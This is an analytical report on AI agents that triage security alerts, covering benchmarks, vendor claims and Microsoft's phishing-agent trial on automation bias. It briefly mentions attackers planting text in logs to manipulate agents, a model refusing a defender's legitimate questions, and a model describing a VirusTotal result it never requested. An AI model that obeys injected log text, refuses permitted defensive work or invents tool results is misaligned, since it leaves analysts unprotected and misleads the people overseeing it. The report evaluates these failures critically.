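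These models are newer than GPT-4.1, which must account for some of the difference. But the agent in SIABench starts with the right file, so it cannot make the most common mistake in ALERT-BENCH, which was to search the wrong log and find nothing. The sample is also small and contains a high proportion of attacks. One of its two parts has 5 attack alerts and 30 harmless ones. Each of the four models recognised four of the five attacks in that part, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

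SIABench also contains 25 longer investigations of real attacks, divided into 229 questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about four-fifths of the questions correctly, but it got every answer right in only eight investigations. Some errors led to others. When a model failed to extract a malicious file, for example, it also failed every later question about that file. To check whether the models had memorised published solutions, Jajodia and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 20 questions that appeared after its training data ended, and it answered 17 correctly.

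In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested how much searching the logs contributes to a model's verdict. They wrote one deliberately vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", and paired it with half an hour of logs from either an attack on a web server or a quiet period on the same server. Four models judged each version 100 times, and they could answer "uncertain". Given only the alert and a summary of the logs, no model called the attack malicious in any run. When the models could query the logs, they called it malicious in 81% to 100% of runs and benign in at most 4%.

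GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time, but it also answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on the quiet period. In a SOC, it would have caught this attack but left the quiet period unresolved. The study repeated one case many times, so its percentages show how consistent the models were on that attack, not how often they would miss attacks in general. Eilertsen and colleagues also warn that attackers can manipulate such systems by writing text into the logs that an agent reads.

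### Stronger models, harder investigations

Most tests of newer models start with a real attack and measure how much of it the agent can reconstruct. They show which attacks are hard for agents to recognise, but they don't give a miss rate for closed alerts.

In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) simulated two companies with hundreds of thousands of log entries and hid 74 kinds of attack in them. They also planted harmless lookalikes, such as employees signing in from abroad on unknown devices. Their agents, most of which ran on GPT-5.5, reported 91% to 96% of the conclusions a competent investigator should reach and clearly outperformed a fixed playbook written by experts. Tripling the number of lookalikes barely changed the scores. But between 28% and 39% of the addresses and domains the agents listed as signs of the attack were unrelated to it.

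The agents did worst when no single event looked wrong. When an attacker diverted invoice payments through plausible emails spread over weeks, the agents reached only 38% to 75% of the expected conclusions, depending on the design. When an employee downloaded files in bulk before resigning, they reached 52% to 72%. That employee used a valid password and had permission to open the files, so the unusual amount was the only sign of theft. The benchmark comes from Legion Security, a vendor, and its comparison with human investigators is still under way, so nobody yet knows whether people would do better on these cases.

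*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard of evidence, crediting agents with finding an attacker's action only if they had retrieved enough log records to prove it. The agents began with three leads, only one of which came from the attack. On average, the eleven models tested retrieved enough records to prove 44.3% of the actions that the logs could prove, but the records cited in their final reports proved only 25.0%. An analyst who checks such an agent's work by reading its report will therefore see less than the agent found.

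*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) also reports high scores, on 31 questions from a security competition about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%. However, the competition data has been public since 2017, and some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the logs. Claude Fable 5 also refused to continue at some point in 5 of its 93 runs, presumably because its safeguards mistook a defender's questions for an attacker's.

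Security Today (2026) reports a benchmark in which agents had to find malicious events without knowing how many there were. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 2% of the events and often stopped early, as though the task were complete.

The scores in these tests range from about 2% to 96%, partly because they measure different things and partly because some tasks guide the agent much more than others. The competition questions reveal that an attack took place and specify what to look for. In the benchmark that Security Today describes, the agent has to decide what to search and when to stop. A triage agent has an alert to start from, but it still has to decide when it has investigated enough, and the agents in ALERT-BENCH made mistakes in that decision. Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but none of these tests measures how many attack alerts the stronger models would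 close.

### A test on an organisation's own past alerts

Published results also depend on the logs. When Wang and colleagues removed the network logs and left only the records from individual computers, the average score fell by just 1.6 percentage points. Yet the agents' reports no longer proved 35.5% of the actions that they had proved before, even though the remaining logs still held enough evidence. Some of that change may be ordinary variation between runs. Either way, a benchmark score will not tell an organisation which attacks an agent would miss in its own network, and it should find out before the agent closes anything. It can do so with old alerts:

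1. Collect attack alerts from as many separate intrusions as possible. Few organisations have enough real ones, as the NCSA's eleven successful attacks in four years suggest, so include alerts from penetration tests and simulated attacks. These also help with a bias in the real cases, which include only attacks that somebody noticed. Make sure that some cases involve valid passwords and slow theft.

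2. Add harmless alerts from every common rule, and above all from the rules that the attacks set off. Without lookalikes, the test can be as easy as ALERT-BENCH was for the one-line script. An old closure does not prove that an alert was harmless, since analysts make mistakes too, so have two people check each case independently.

3. Restore what was known at the time. Hide the old tickets, incident reports and closing notes from the agent, along with any log entries from after the moment when it would have decided. Reputation services need the same care, because VirusTotal may now flag a domain that no antivirus engine recognised on the night of the attack. Check too that the old logs still exist. If the SOC has deleted them, the agent's searches will come back empty for a reason that would not apply in live use.

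4. Set aside some alerts for adjusting the agent's instructions, and keep the rest unseen until the final test. Put all alerts from one intrusion in the same group, or the agent's instructions will already fit the attacks it is about to face.

5. Run each alert several times with the exact model, instructions and permissions planned for live use. Record the queries as well as the verdicts. Elastic, which sells security software, warns that a model can declare a malicious file clean by describing a VirusTotal result that it never requested. A correct verdict that rests on an invented lookup should count as a failure. Refusals, crashes and "uncertain" verdicts count as escalations only if the software really does pass those alerts to a person.

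6. Count the missed attack alerts, the intrusions from which the agent escalated nothing, and the harmless alerts it escalated. Convert the results to the real queue before judging the workload. An agent that escalates 1% of harmless alerts would send people about 100 a week in the example SOC, five times the number of attack alerts.

7. Give analysts a sample of the same alerts under normal time pressure, without the agent's verdicts, and compare the results case by case. AIDA, for example, caught 86 attack alerts that Direct-Prompt had missed and missed two that Direct-Prompt had caught. Multiply the analysts' recall by the share of attack alerts that the team actually opens to get the figure that the agent has to beat.

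The number of attack alerts in a controlled test limits how precisely the test can measure an agent's miss rate. If an agent misses none of *n* independent attack cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This upper limit is about 14% after 20 cases without a miss and 5% after 60. Sixty alerts from one intrusion do not count as 60 independent cases, because the agent may treat them all alike. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect recall for a triage agent on a set of six invented alerts, four of which were attacks. An agent that misses a third of all attacks would still catch all four about one time in five.

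The SOC should examine the individual misses more closely than the totals. If the agent closed an alert because it searched the wrong log, better instructions or access may solve the problem, and the SOC can test the change on fresh alerts. If no log contained the deciding fact, as with the student tunnels at the university SOC, the organisation can record that fact where the agent can query it, or leave such alerts to people. The SOC should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the SOC changes its logging, because either change can bring back errors that had been fixed.

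## What vendors and early adopters report, and what their figures measure

Vendors and early adopters mostly publish figures on things other than missed attacks, such as how many teams use AI, how fast an agent works, how many of its escalations prove useful, and how often an analyst agrees with it. A controlled test can count missed attacks because the testers know the right answers, but neither a SOC running an agent on live alerts nor the vendor that sold it the agent has those answers.

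### How many SOCs use AI

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 people who work in security monitoring and operations. Of these, 79% used AI or machine learning tools, 36% as a defined part of their SOC's operations and 43% outside any defined workflow. Most had bought their tools (38% used a vendor's product as it came and 31% customised one), while 20% had built their own.

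The question covered any AI or machine learning tool, so the 79% would include an analyst who pastes a log entry into a chatbot, as well as anomaly detection that predates language models. Triage agents that close alerts are a much narrower category, and the survey total can't show how common they are. Crowley is more worried about the informal use, because analysts may trust output they lack the expertise to challenge.

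Prophet Security's survey of 250 people found that 40% ran AI in their SOC, 56% were evaluating or piloting it, and 4% had ruled it out. Of the teams running it, 72% said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. But 46% of the teams that had built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them. Prophet sells the ready-made alternative, so it has a reason to publicise that figure, though in-house tools do need continuous maintenance.

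### What product figures count

To judge a performance figure, a buyer needs to know how many cases it covers, who decided which verdicts were right, and how many attacks the agent missed. An agent can miss attacks and still have a high overall accuracy score.

eSentire, a hired security service, uses Anthropic's Claude models to investigate alerts. According to Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, the system reached 95% accuracy over 1,000 investigations, with eSentire's top analysts as the standard. This is better than most marketing figures, since it has a denominator and a source of truth. It still leaves about 50 investigations in which the system and the analysts disagreed, and the percentage doesn't show whether the system raised false alarms in those cases or dismissed attacks.

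Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* reports that one customer, Mysten Labs, cut false positives by 90–95% after deploying Dropzone's agent. The post doesn't give the number of alerts before or after, or explain who decided that they were false. If Dropzone uses "false positive" in the loose sense common among vendors, the claim means that far fewer harmless alerts now reach the staff. That would be a relief to them, but an agent that closed nearly every alert, including real threats, would achieve the same reduction.

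Merlin Gillespie, chief technology officer of Cybanetix, makes this criticism of the whole industry in Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached*. He says alert reduction is the figure vendors cite most and the one most likely to hide risk. In the example SOC, a vendor whose agent closed 9,900 of the week's 10,000 alerts could advertise a 99% reduction whether the remaining 100 contained all 20 attack alerts or none.

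*SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, gives a fuller picture by reporting both missed attacks and false alarms. Its agent missed 14 of 475 attack cases and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless ones. With both rates, a buyer can estimate the agent's effect on a real queue, which the 97% detection rate alone would not show. At those rates, the agent would find 19 of the example SOC's 20 weekly attack alerts, but it would also escalate about 2,660 harmless ones, more than the 2,000 alerts the analysts have time to open. The number of false alarms might be much lower in practice, because an ordinary queue probably contains more easy cases than a benchmark does.

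Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its phishing agent. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts who had the agent's help found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute.

### A randomised trial with Dropzone's agent

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports another randomised trial. The alliance, a non-profit industry body, assigned 148 participants with varying experience of SOC and incident response work to investigate alerts either with Dropzone's agent or manually with Amazon's and Microsoft's standard security tools. Everyone investigated two simulated cases, one involving unauthorised access to files stored in Amazon's cloud and the other a run of failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords in bulk.

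| Case | Time, manual | Time, with Dropzone | Accuracy, manual | Accuracy, with Dropzone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | 105 minutes | 58 minutes | 68% | 97% |
| Failed logins | 78 minutes | 30 minutes | 63% | 85% |

These are Dropzone's figures. The times match the alliance's headline claim that assisted analysts were 45–61% faster. Its claim that they were 22–29% more accurate fits the table only as percentage points, since accuracy rose by 29 points in the cloud storage case and 22 in the other. The press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) swaps those two numbers between the cases. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the same accuracy for the assisted group but puts the manual group at 86% and 81%, which would shrink the gains to 11 and 4 points. The alliance's range supports the larger gains, though even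 the smaller ones would be welcome from a tool that roughly halves the time.

Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study, but elsewhere calls the work independent. The alliance describes the company as a corporate member that supported the project without influencing its content, and says the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Random assignment also protects against some kinds of bias, such as keener analysts choosing the AI tool.

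In the trial, however, the agent only assisted, and a person decided every case. Both alerts had already passed triage and needed someone to confirm a suspected attack. The results therefore support giving analysts an agent that gathers evidence, but they don't show whether the agent can safely close alerts by itself. Dropzone makes this distinction in its own account, but also says that its agents "completely automate Tier 1 triage", which the trial did not examine.

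The alliance's summary and press release and Dropzone's posts also don't mention any case in which the agent was wrong. Assisted analysts were 85% accurate in the failed-login case, so roughly one in seven reached the wrong conclusion, if accuracy means the share who reached the right one, as Dropzone describes it. The agent may have misled them, or they may have rejected a correct verdict. These two explanations have opposite implications for how much to rely on human review.

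Virtualization Review's article reports that both groups were about equally confident, at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale, and takes this as a sign that the gains did not come from overreliance on automation. Confidence ratings can't show whether analysts relied too much on it. Automation bias does harm only when the automated verdict is wrong, so a test for it has to include wrong verdicts and count how many the analysts catch.

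Dropzone also emphasizes fatigue. The completeness of the manual group's reports fell by 29% between the first case and the second, compared with 16% for the assisted group. The company infers that quality normally declines over a shift and that its agent prevents this. But the two cases together took the manual group only about three hours, and some of the decline may have occurred because the second case was harder to document.

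### Databricks: alerts that nobody used to read

In July 2026 the data software company Databricks described how it uses agents in its own SOC. Its analysts had always prioritized high- and medium-severity alerts and left low-severity ones largely uninvestigated. The team first gave all the alert data to one model with one prompt, and the model escalated half of the alerts. Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino explain in *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks* that the model lacked background on what was normal for each source of alerts.

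The team replaced it with 17 agents, each responsible for one source. Fixed rules first pick out known harmless patterns, such as a trusted service account doing its usual work. Depending on the source, these rules settle 30–95% of the alerts without calling a language model. For the rest, an agent looks up the user's last six months of alerts, consults a separate threat intelligence agent if necessary, and decides whether to close the alert, monitor it or escalate it to the analysts, who see only escalated alerts.

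By the time of the post, the system had triaged more than 18,000 alerts, taking a median of 10.5 seconds each, and escalated 3.2% of them, or about 580. The escalated alerts were roughly ten times as likely to be real as the high- and medium-severity alerts in the ordinary queue. In one case, a user had downloaded and run cracked software. In several others, the alert looked weak by itself but was the third or fourth suspicious signal from the same person, a pattern that an analyst who reads alerts one at a time can easily miss.

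This is a substantial gain, because most of these alerts would have gone unread and the team would have missed the problems the agents found. If the agents also closed some alerts about real attacks, the team would probably have missed most of those attacks anyway. People still handle the more severe alerts, which limits what the SOC could lose.

The tenfold figure compares an unfiltered queue with a filtered one. The high- and medium-severity alerts came straight from detection rules, while the low-severity ones had already been investigated. Shapton and colleagues don't give the two rates behind the ratio, which could mean a rise from 1% to 10% or from 9% to 90%. Either way, the ratio measures precision, so it can't show how many attacks the agents closed.

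There was almost no evidence on that question when Databricks published. Analysts labelled only the escalated alerts, so about 17,400 verdicts had no human check, although an engineer can inspect the fixed rules that produced many of them. The system also has a spending cap that stops a batch and records the remaining alerts as skipped. If a batch ever reaches the cap, agents will have reviewed less than the claimed 100% of low-severity alerts.

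Labelling only escalations also gives the team one-sided feedback for tuning the agents. When an analyst disagrees with an escalation, the team learns that the agent should have closed the alert. The team gets no such feedback when an agent wrongly closes an alert, because no analyst has seen it. Repeated tuning could therefore make the agent too ready to close alerts, while its escalations looked better and better. Databricks planned to let analysts label closed alerts too.

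The company also reports saving more than 6,500 analyst hours in the first 30 days. If the 18,000 alerts came from the same period, that is about 22 minutes per alert, a reasonable time for a manual investigation. Reading every low-severity alert at that pace would have taken about 40 full-time staff, so the team had left most of these alerts unread. The figure therefore estimates the time people would have needed to provide the new coverage. Managers could not cut that much staff time, because analysts had never worked most of those hours.

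### Anthropic's CLUE

Anthropic's security team has built a similar system for the company's own alerts. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Looks Up Evidence (CLUE) investigates every incoming alert before an analyst sees it. It searches internal documents, code and staff messages as well as security logs, then assigns a verdict and a confidence score. For example, it can find a chat from that morning in which colleagues discussed planned maintenance. This gives it some of the local knowledge that a junior analyst learns on the job.

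Before CLUE, roughly one in three alerts was a false positive. The rate has since fallen to 7%, which Anthropic says lets analysts spend their time on signals that matter. As with Databricks, sending people a better mix of alerts is valuable, but the false positive rate does not measure missed attacks. Suppose 300 alerts used to reach the analysts, 200 of them real. An agent that passed on 186 real alerts and 14 harmless ones would have a false positive rate of 7%. An agent that passed on 93 real alerts and 7 harmless ones would have the same rate, even though it had closed more than half of the real alerts.

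Anthropic estimates that CLUE did 1,870 hours of work in 30 days, based on 12,000 queries and 27,000 tool calls. At the reported average of 25 tool calls per session, that is about 1,080 investigations, each credited with about 1.75 hours of human work. Anthropic also says that 25 calls is far more than an analyst could reasonably make by hand. The estimate therefore includes lookups that no analyst would have done, which may have improved the investigations but did not save analysts any time.

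The company says accuracy is harder to quantify than speed. Its team reviews CLUE's verdicts and tracks disagreements, but is still working out how often Claude catches things that analysts would miss and how often it misses things they would catch.

Christopher Luft, a co-founder of the security vendor LimaCharlie, is less cautious and treats the two systems as proof that AI agents can triage alerts (*Agentic alert triage works. Anthropic and Databricks published the staffing bill*, 2026). He argues, however, that few other organisations could afford to build and maintain them. He also points out that the teams disagree about design. Databricks got better results from narrow, step-by-step instructions, while Anthropic found that Claude uncovered useful context when it could choose its own path. Neither company gives a miss rate, so it is unclear which design catches more attacks.

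### Slack's critic

The workplace messaging company Slack has tried to make its agents check one another. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* explains that the first version, in May 2025, was little more than a 300-word prompt. Its investigations were sometimes excellent, but it sometimes jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its evidence helped only a little, so the engineers gave that job to a separate agent.

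In the later design, a Director agent asks questions and four Expert agents answer them from different sources: login records, cloud systems, source code and threat intelligence. A Critic agent then reads the Experts' findings and the searches behind them, and scores each finding for credibility. It builds a timeline from the most credible findings, and the Director uses the timeline to decide what to ask next.

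In the case Slack published, a suspicious sequence of commands triggered an alert. The commands came from a legitimate monitoring job, but a program further up the chain that launched them had exposed a credential in its command line, where others might read it. The Expert judged the credential handling secure. The Critic noticed the exposed credential, the Director redirected the investigation, and the final report recommended escalation. Slack's staff passed the problem to the team responsible for the service.

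Slack's Critic turned a reassuring finding into an escalation, whereas AIDA's Adversary and Judge reduced false alarms in the ALERT-BENCH experiments but did not seem to catch more attacks. However, Slack's Expert had already retrieved the record containing the credential. A critic that reads only what others have retrieved is unlikely to catch an attack if no one searched the log that would reveal it. Letting the Critic decide what the Director sees also carries some risk, since a true finding with a low score may drop out of the timeline.

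The example shows that a second agent can catch a serious error, but one success chosen by the system's makers can't establish a miss rate, and Slack gives no accuracy figures. Slack's engineers say they now supervise investigations during on-call shifts instead of gathering the evidence themselves, so a person may still notice what the Critic misses.

### Elastic: from 60% to 92% agreement

Elastic reports that the verdicts of the agents in its own SOC were right about 60% of the time at first and 92% after a redesign that kept the same model. The original agents had seen little beyond the current alert. Their summaries were wrong so often that analysts stopped reading them, because working through a wrong one took longer than triaging the case by hand.

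The redesign gave the agents much of what an experienced analyst would know. They now receive the detection engineers' instructions for the rule that fired, the cases analysts closed under that rule in the past 30 days, and personnel data showing whether the user has just joined the company or is about to leave. One agent looks for patterns in the closed cases, another investigates and reaches a verdict, and a third writes a short summary for the analyst.

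These changes very likely improved the verdicts. But Elastic measures correctness by comparing the agent's verdict with the reason the analyst selects when closing the case, so the 92% is a rate of agreement. That rate can rise because the agent becomes more accurate or because analysts more often adopt its verdicts.

The 60% was probably the more independent measurement, because analysts were ignoring the summaries at the time and mostly reached their own conclusions. As the verdicts improved, they began to read the summary, check it, and close the case straight away. Elastic's template specifies an opening line written for "an analyst who has 5 seconds", with no hedging. After the redesign, the company also added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closing notes and closes it in one click. The button came too late to explain the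 whole rise, but it makes agreeing much less work than disagreeing, which will affect every later measurement.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each case has two possible verdicts. The agent is right in 62.5% of cases, analysts working alone are right in 90%, and their errors are independent. When the analysts check every case, they and the agent agree if both are right or both are wrong:

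0.625 × 0.90 + 0.375 × 0.10 = 0.60

If the analysts accept 80% of the agent's verdicts unchecked and judge the remaining 20% as before, agreement rises to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92, although the agent has not improved.

| | Analysts check every case | Analysts accept 80% unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's verdicts that are right | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Agreement between agent and analyst | 60% | 92% |
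| Final verdicts that are right | 90% | 68% |

In this extreme case, the measured "accuracy" has gone up by 32 points while the SOC's decisions have become much worse. Elastic's agents surely did improve, but the company's figure would look the same whether decisions got better or worse.

A second difficulty is that the pattern-finding agent's prompt tells it to treat analysts' past verdicts as the truth. If analysts have been closing a certain kind of attack as harmless, the agent will learn to do the same, and its agreement with them will rise. When an analyst then accepts the agent's verdict with one click, that closure joins the history the agent consults for the next case. A single early mistake can therefore become a pattern supported by several closed cases.

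Elastic says an agent needs to know if a rule has fired 50 times and 48 of the alerts were false positives, and a good analyst would need to know this too. But an agent that relied only on that history and called every alert from the rule a false positive would agree with a perfectly accurate analyst 96% of the time. It would also miss the other two alerts if they were attacks.

The 92% probably leaves out many of the closures that matter most, because the agent's verdict can be compared with an analyst's only when an analyst selects a closing reason. In a companion post, Elastic describes how its system closes alerts before an analyst is involved. The system first runs up to 16 fixed queries for known harmless explanations. An agent then closes any alert it rates as a false positive with high confidence, before a case exists. Another agent can close cases later, after a fuller investigation.

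Some of the risk comes from ordinary rules rather than the language model. One query closes an alert if its source address also appears in a recent low-risk sign-in to the company's login service. This is a sensible way to close many harmless alerts, but an intruder working through an employee's infected laptop could share the employee's address.

Elastic reports that investigations which took an analyst 30 minutes now finish in under three. It acknowledges that the system can miss unusual cases that a person would catch. The system tags every automatic closure with a reason so that analysts can look it up later, but Elastic gives no figure for how many closures they have looked up or how many proved wrong.

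### Telling agreement from accuracy

Others besides Elastic rely on agreement between agents and analysts. Banstola and colleagues also counted matching verdicts at the university SOC, where analysts had seen the agent's draft before filing their own verdicts. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends agreement as a test for expanding automation. It advises a SOC to pick one rule with a high false positive rate, have a model classify every alert from it, and compare the model's verdicts with a human reviewer's for two weeks. If agreement is tolerable, the SOC can move on to the next rule.

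Starting with a single rule and read-only access is prudent, but a noisy rule makes it easiest for a careless agent to look accurate. If the rule fires 500 times in two weeks and one alert comes from an attack, an agent that closes every alert will agree with an accurate reviewer 99.8% of the time. Many two-week periods will include no attack, and the comparison then can't measure recall, the share of attacks the agent catches.

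A SOC can test whether analysts are deferring to the agent by having them review a random sample of cases without seeing its conclusions. If the rate at Elastic stayed at about 92% under these conditions, that would mean the agents had become much better at reaching the conclusions that analysts reach independently. A fall towards 60% would suggest that much of the improvement came from analysts accepting what they were shown.

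Blind review doesn't remove errors that the analyst and agent share. If both treat a certain remote-access tool as always legitimate, they will agree about it even when an intruder is using it. Withholding past closures from the agent on some test cases would show how far it depends on analysts' habits. To find out whether those habits are wrong, the SOC needs cases whose answers were established independently, such as incidents that later had a forensic investigation or planted test cases.

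The results should also separate attacks from harmless alerts, because a high overall rate of agreement can hide missed attacks. Anthropic's guide recommends Atomic Red Team, a free library of small, safe attack simulations, for checking whether a company's logs record an attacker's actions. When a simulation raises an alert, the SOC can also use it to test the triage agent, because the SOC already knows the right answer.

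## Which of the agent's verdicts a person should review

When a triage agent judges an alert malicious, a person will normally look at it, because somebody has to deal with the attack. A benign verdict calls for no action, so the SOC has to decide whether anyone should review it. Reviewing all of them would use up most of the time the agent saves, but if nobody reviews any, the attacks it misses will go undetected. The most direct evidence comes from Microsoft's randomised trial of its phishing agent. The trial's author concluded that people should not review benign verdicts.

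### Reasonable trust and automation bias

An analyst can reasonably accept an agent's verdict after a quick look. If the agent is right about 95 of every 100 emails it calls harmless, and she would be right about fewer on her own, she will make fewer errors by accepting its verdicts. Her trust becomes automation bias when she checks less than the evidence warrants, such as when she skips past a new forwarding rule in the log because the agent wrote "harmless".

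A simple agreement rate doesn't show whether people followed correct advice or wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, therefore counts four outcomes: following correct advice, overriding correct advice, following wrong advice and overriding wrong advice. Some people who follow wrong advice would have made the same error without it, so a study needs a second group that judges the same cases unaided to find out how many errors the advice caused.

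The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. One of its main examples is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and knew which were wrong. Requiring some participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made them accept more wrong ones. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for the others. People who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

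The kind of error mattered more than any of this. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A SOC should expect a similar pattern, in which an analyst will notice that a report names the wrong machine but may not notice that the agent has misunderstood what the machine is for.

Other studies have found people too suspicious of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Expertise also seems to reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four had all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and where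 such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the other studies had tested online workers with little reason to care about the answer.

### A trial with planted errors

In Microsoft's trial, Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each of them 25 emails to judge. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Expert graders found 11 of the 93 to be malicious.

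The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors for the analysts to catch. To create a missed attack, he took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to harmless and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the explanation for a genuine one. Each analyst's 25 emails included one planted miss and one planted false alarm.

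The control group of 52 analysts read their emails in random order and saw no reference to AI. A second group of 56 analysts read the emails marked malicious first and saw the agent's verdict and explanation for every email. Bono told them that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones were correct, which was true of the emails they received. The remaining 59 analysts read their emails in the same order as the second group, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had sorted the emails.

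| Agent's verdict | Analysts' decision | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Analysts who saw a malicious verdict spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group did, and they did not simply confirm the verdict. They wrongly confirmed about half of the planted false alarms, but the control group misjudged nearly as many of the same emails without a verdict to prompt them.

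Benign verdicts had a much larger effect. They raised the share of harmless emails that analysts judged correctly from 65% to 86%. But when the agent had called an attack harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group.

Some of this deference made sense given how the analysts were paid. They earned four points for each malicious email they recognised and one point for each harmless one, and their payment depended on both score and speed. An analyst who accepted all 20 benign verdicts without checking the emails would have scored 19 points on them. One who judged them as the control group did would have averaged about 16 and taken longer. For an employer, a successful phishing attack may cost far more than four wasted investigations, so behaviour that made sense for the analysts could leave the company worse off.

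### The case for leaving benign verdicts unread

The analysts in the trial judged all 25 emails. Bono then calculated what would have happened under resolve-benign, where people read only the emails the agent marks malicious and the agent closes the rest. His headline figure, 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per analyst minute, assumes an agent that makes no mistakes and a queue in which about 12% of emails are malicious. With an agent whose precision and recall are both 80%, the gain is fivefold, or threefold if 20% of the emails are malicious. About four-fifths of the improvement comes from not reading the emails the agent marks benign.

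The agent helped analysts find malicious emails faster, but Microsoft's launch announcement misreported this as an increase in how many were found. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, wrote that the agent "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". That is impossible, because the control group had already found 79% of the malicious emails.

The effect on missed attacks depends on the agent's accuracy. With a perfect agent, recall would rise from the control group's 79% to 88%. An agent with 80% recall passes on four-fifths of the attacks, and analysts recognise 88% of those, so combined recall is 70%. That difference from the control group was not statistically significant, and Bono writes that the productivity gains imply no loss of protection, but the trial is too small to support that claim. After he adjusted for analysts' experience, the estimated loss of recall was four percentage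 points, slightly more than the three-point margin he gives as an example of acceptable change. The true loss could be larger, or there could be none.

He argues for resolve-benign on the grounds that analysts spend a lot of time reviewing benign verdicts but catch few of the agent's misses, because they tend to agree with those verdicts. Applying the trial's rates to a larger queue gives mixed support for this argument.

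Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 119 are malicious, roughly the share in Microsoft's sample. An agent with 80% precision and recall marks 119 emails as malicious, 95 of them correctly. It marks the other 881 as benign, but 24 of those are attacks.

| Who reads the 881 emails | Attacks missed, of 24 | False alarms | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 0 | None |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 11 | 120 | 26 hours |
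| Analysts who perform like the control group | 4 | 300 | 35 hours |

(The paper labels its reading times as seconds. That would mean opening and judging 25 emails in under a minute, so the times above treat them as minutes.)

Analysts who defer too much still catch 13 of the 24 attacks, but they spend about two hours for each extra attack they catch and send 120 harmless emails for further work. Among the emails marked malicious, they find an attack about every four minutes.

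Resolve-benign would let through about 35 attacks in total, because analysts also dismiss 11 of the 95 that the agent flagged correctly. A team with no agent would miss about 25, but would need about 39 hours to read all 1,000 emails, compared with five or six hours under resolve-benign. A company that has time to read every email would therefore save most of a working week by using resolve-benign, but miss about ten more attacks. A company that has never had time to read its reported emails would add five or six hours of work and catch about 84 attacks that it currently misses.

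As agents improve, reviewing their benign verdicts catches fewer attacks. If an agent had 95% recall, the alerts it marked benign would contain only six attacks. Analysts who saw the verdicts would catch about three of them in 26 hours, and they might well do better spending that time on other alerts nobody has opened.

### Planted errors and real ones

Bono made the planted misses from attacks that the agent had detected. Its real misses will be emails it failed to detect, and many of those will look harmless to people too. The agent's own explanation for a real miss will also fit the email better than one borrowed from another message. So reviewers would probably catch fewer real misses than the table suggests, which strengthens the case for resolve-benign. However, the pay scheme may have lowered the catch rate, because a SOC could get more careful checking by rewarding it.

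The samples were also small. Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so the 46% represents about 26 of 56 analysts and the 17% about 9 of 52. A rough calculation puts the true gap between 12 and 46 percentage points. The trial lasted one session of about 50 minutes, too short for analysts to become complacent or learn the agent's weak spots. Microsoft sells the agent and ran the study, although it published the unflattering 46%.

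The results may also not apply to the cloud and identity alerts that the agent now handles in preview. A suspicious email usually contains much of the evidence needed to judge it, whereas an identity alert may depend on a log that the agent never searched. Microsoft says analysts can correct the agent's future behaviour with written feedback, but so far only for email alerts.

### How checking lapses

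Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners, who generally rated over-reliance on AI as a more serious risk than invented facts, biased models or data leaks. They explained it through seven human factors. Junior analysts may not know enough to doubt a verdict. Constant use weakens the habit of checking independently, and as trust grows, people gradually start accepting everything. Time pressure and exhaustion make it tempting to accept verdicts unchecked. Language models can write a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict, and an analyst who shares a decision with software may feel less accountable for it.

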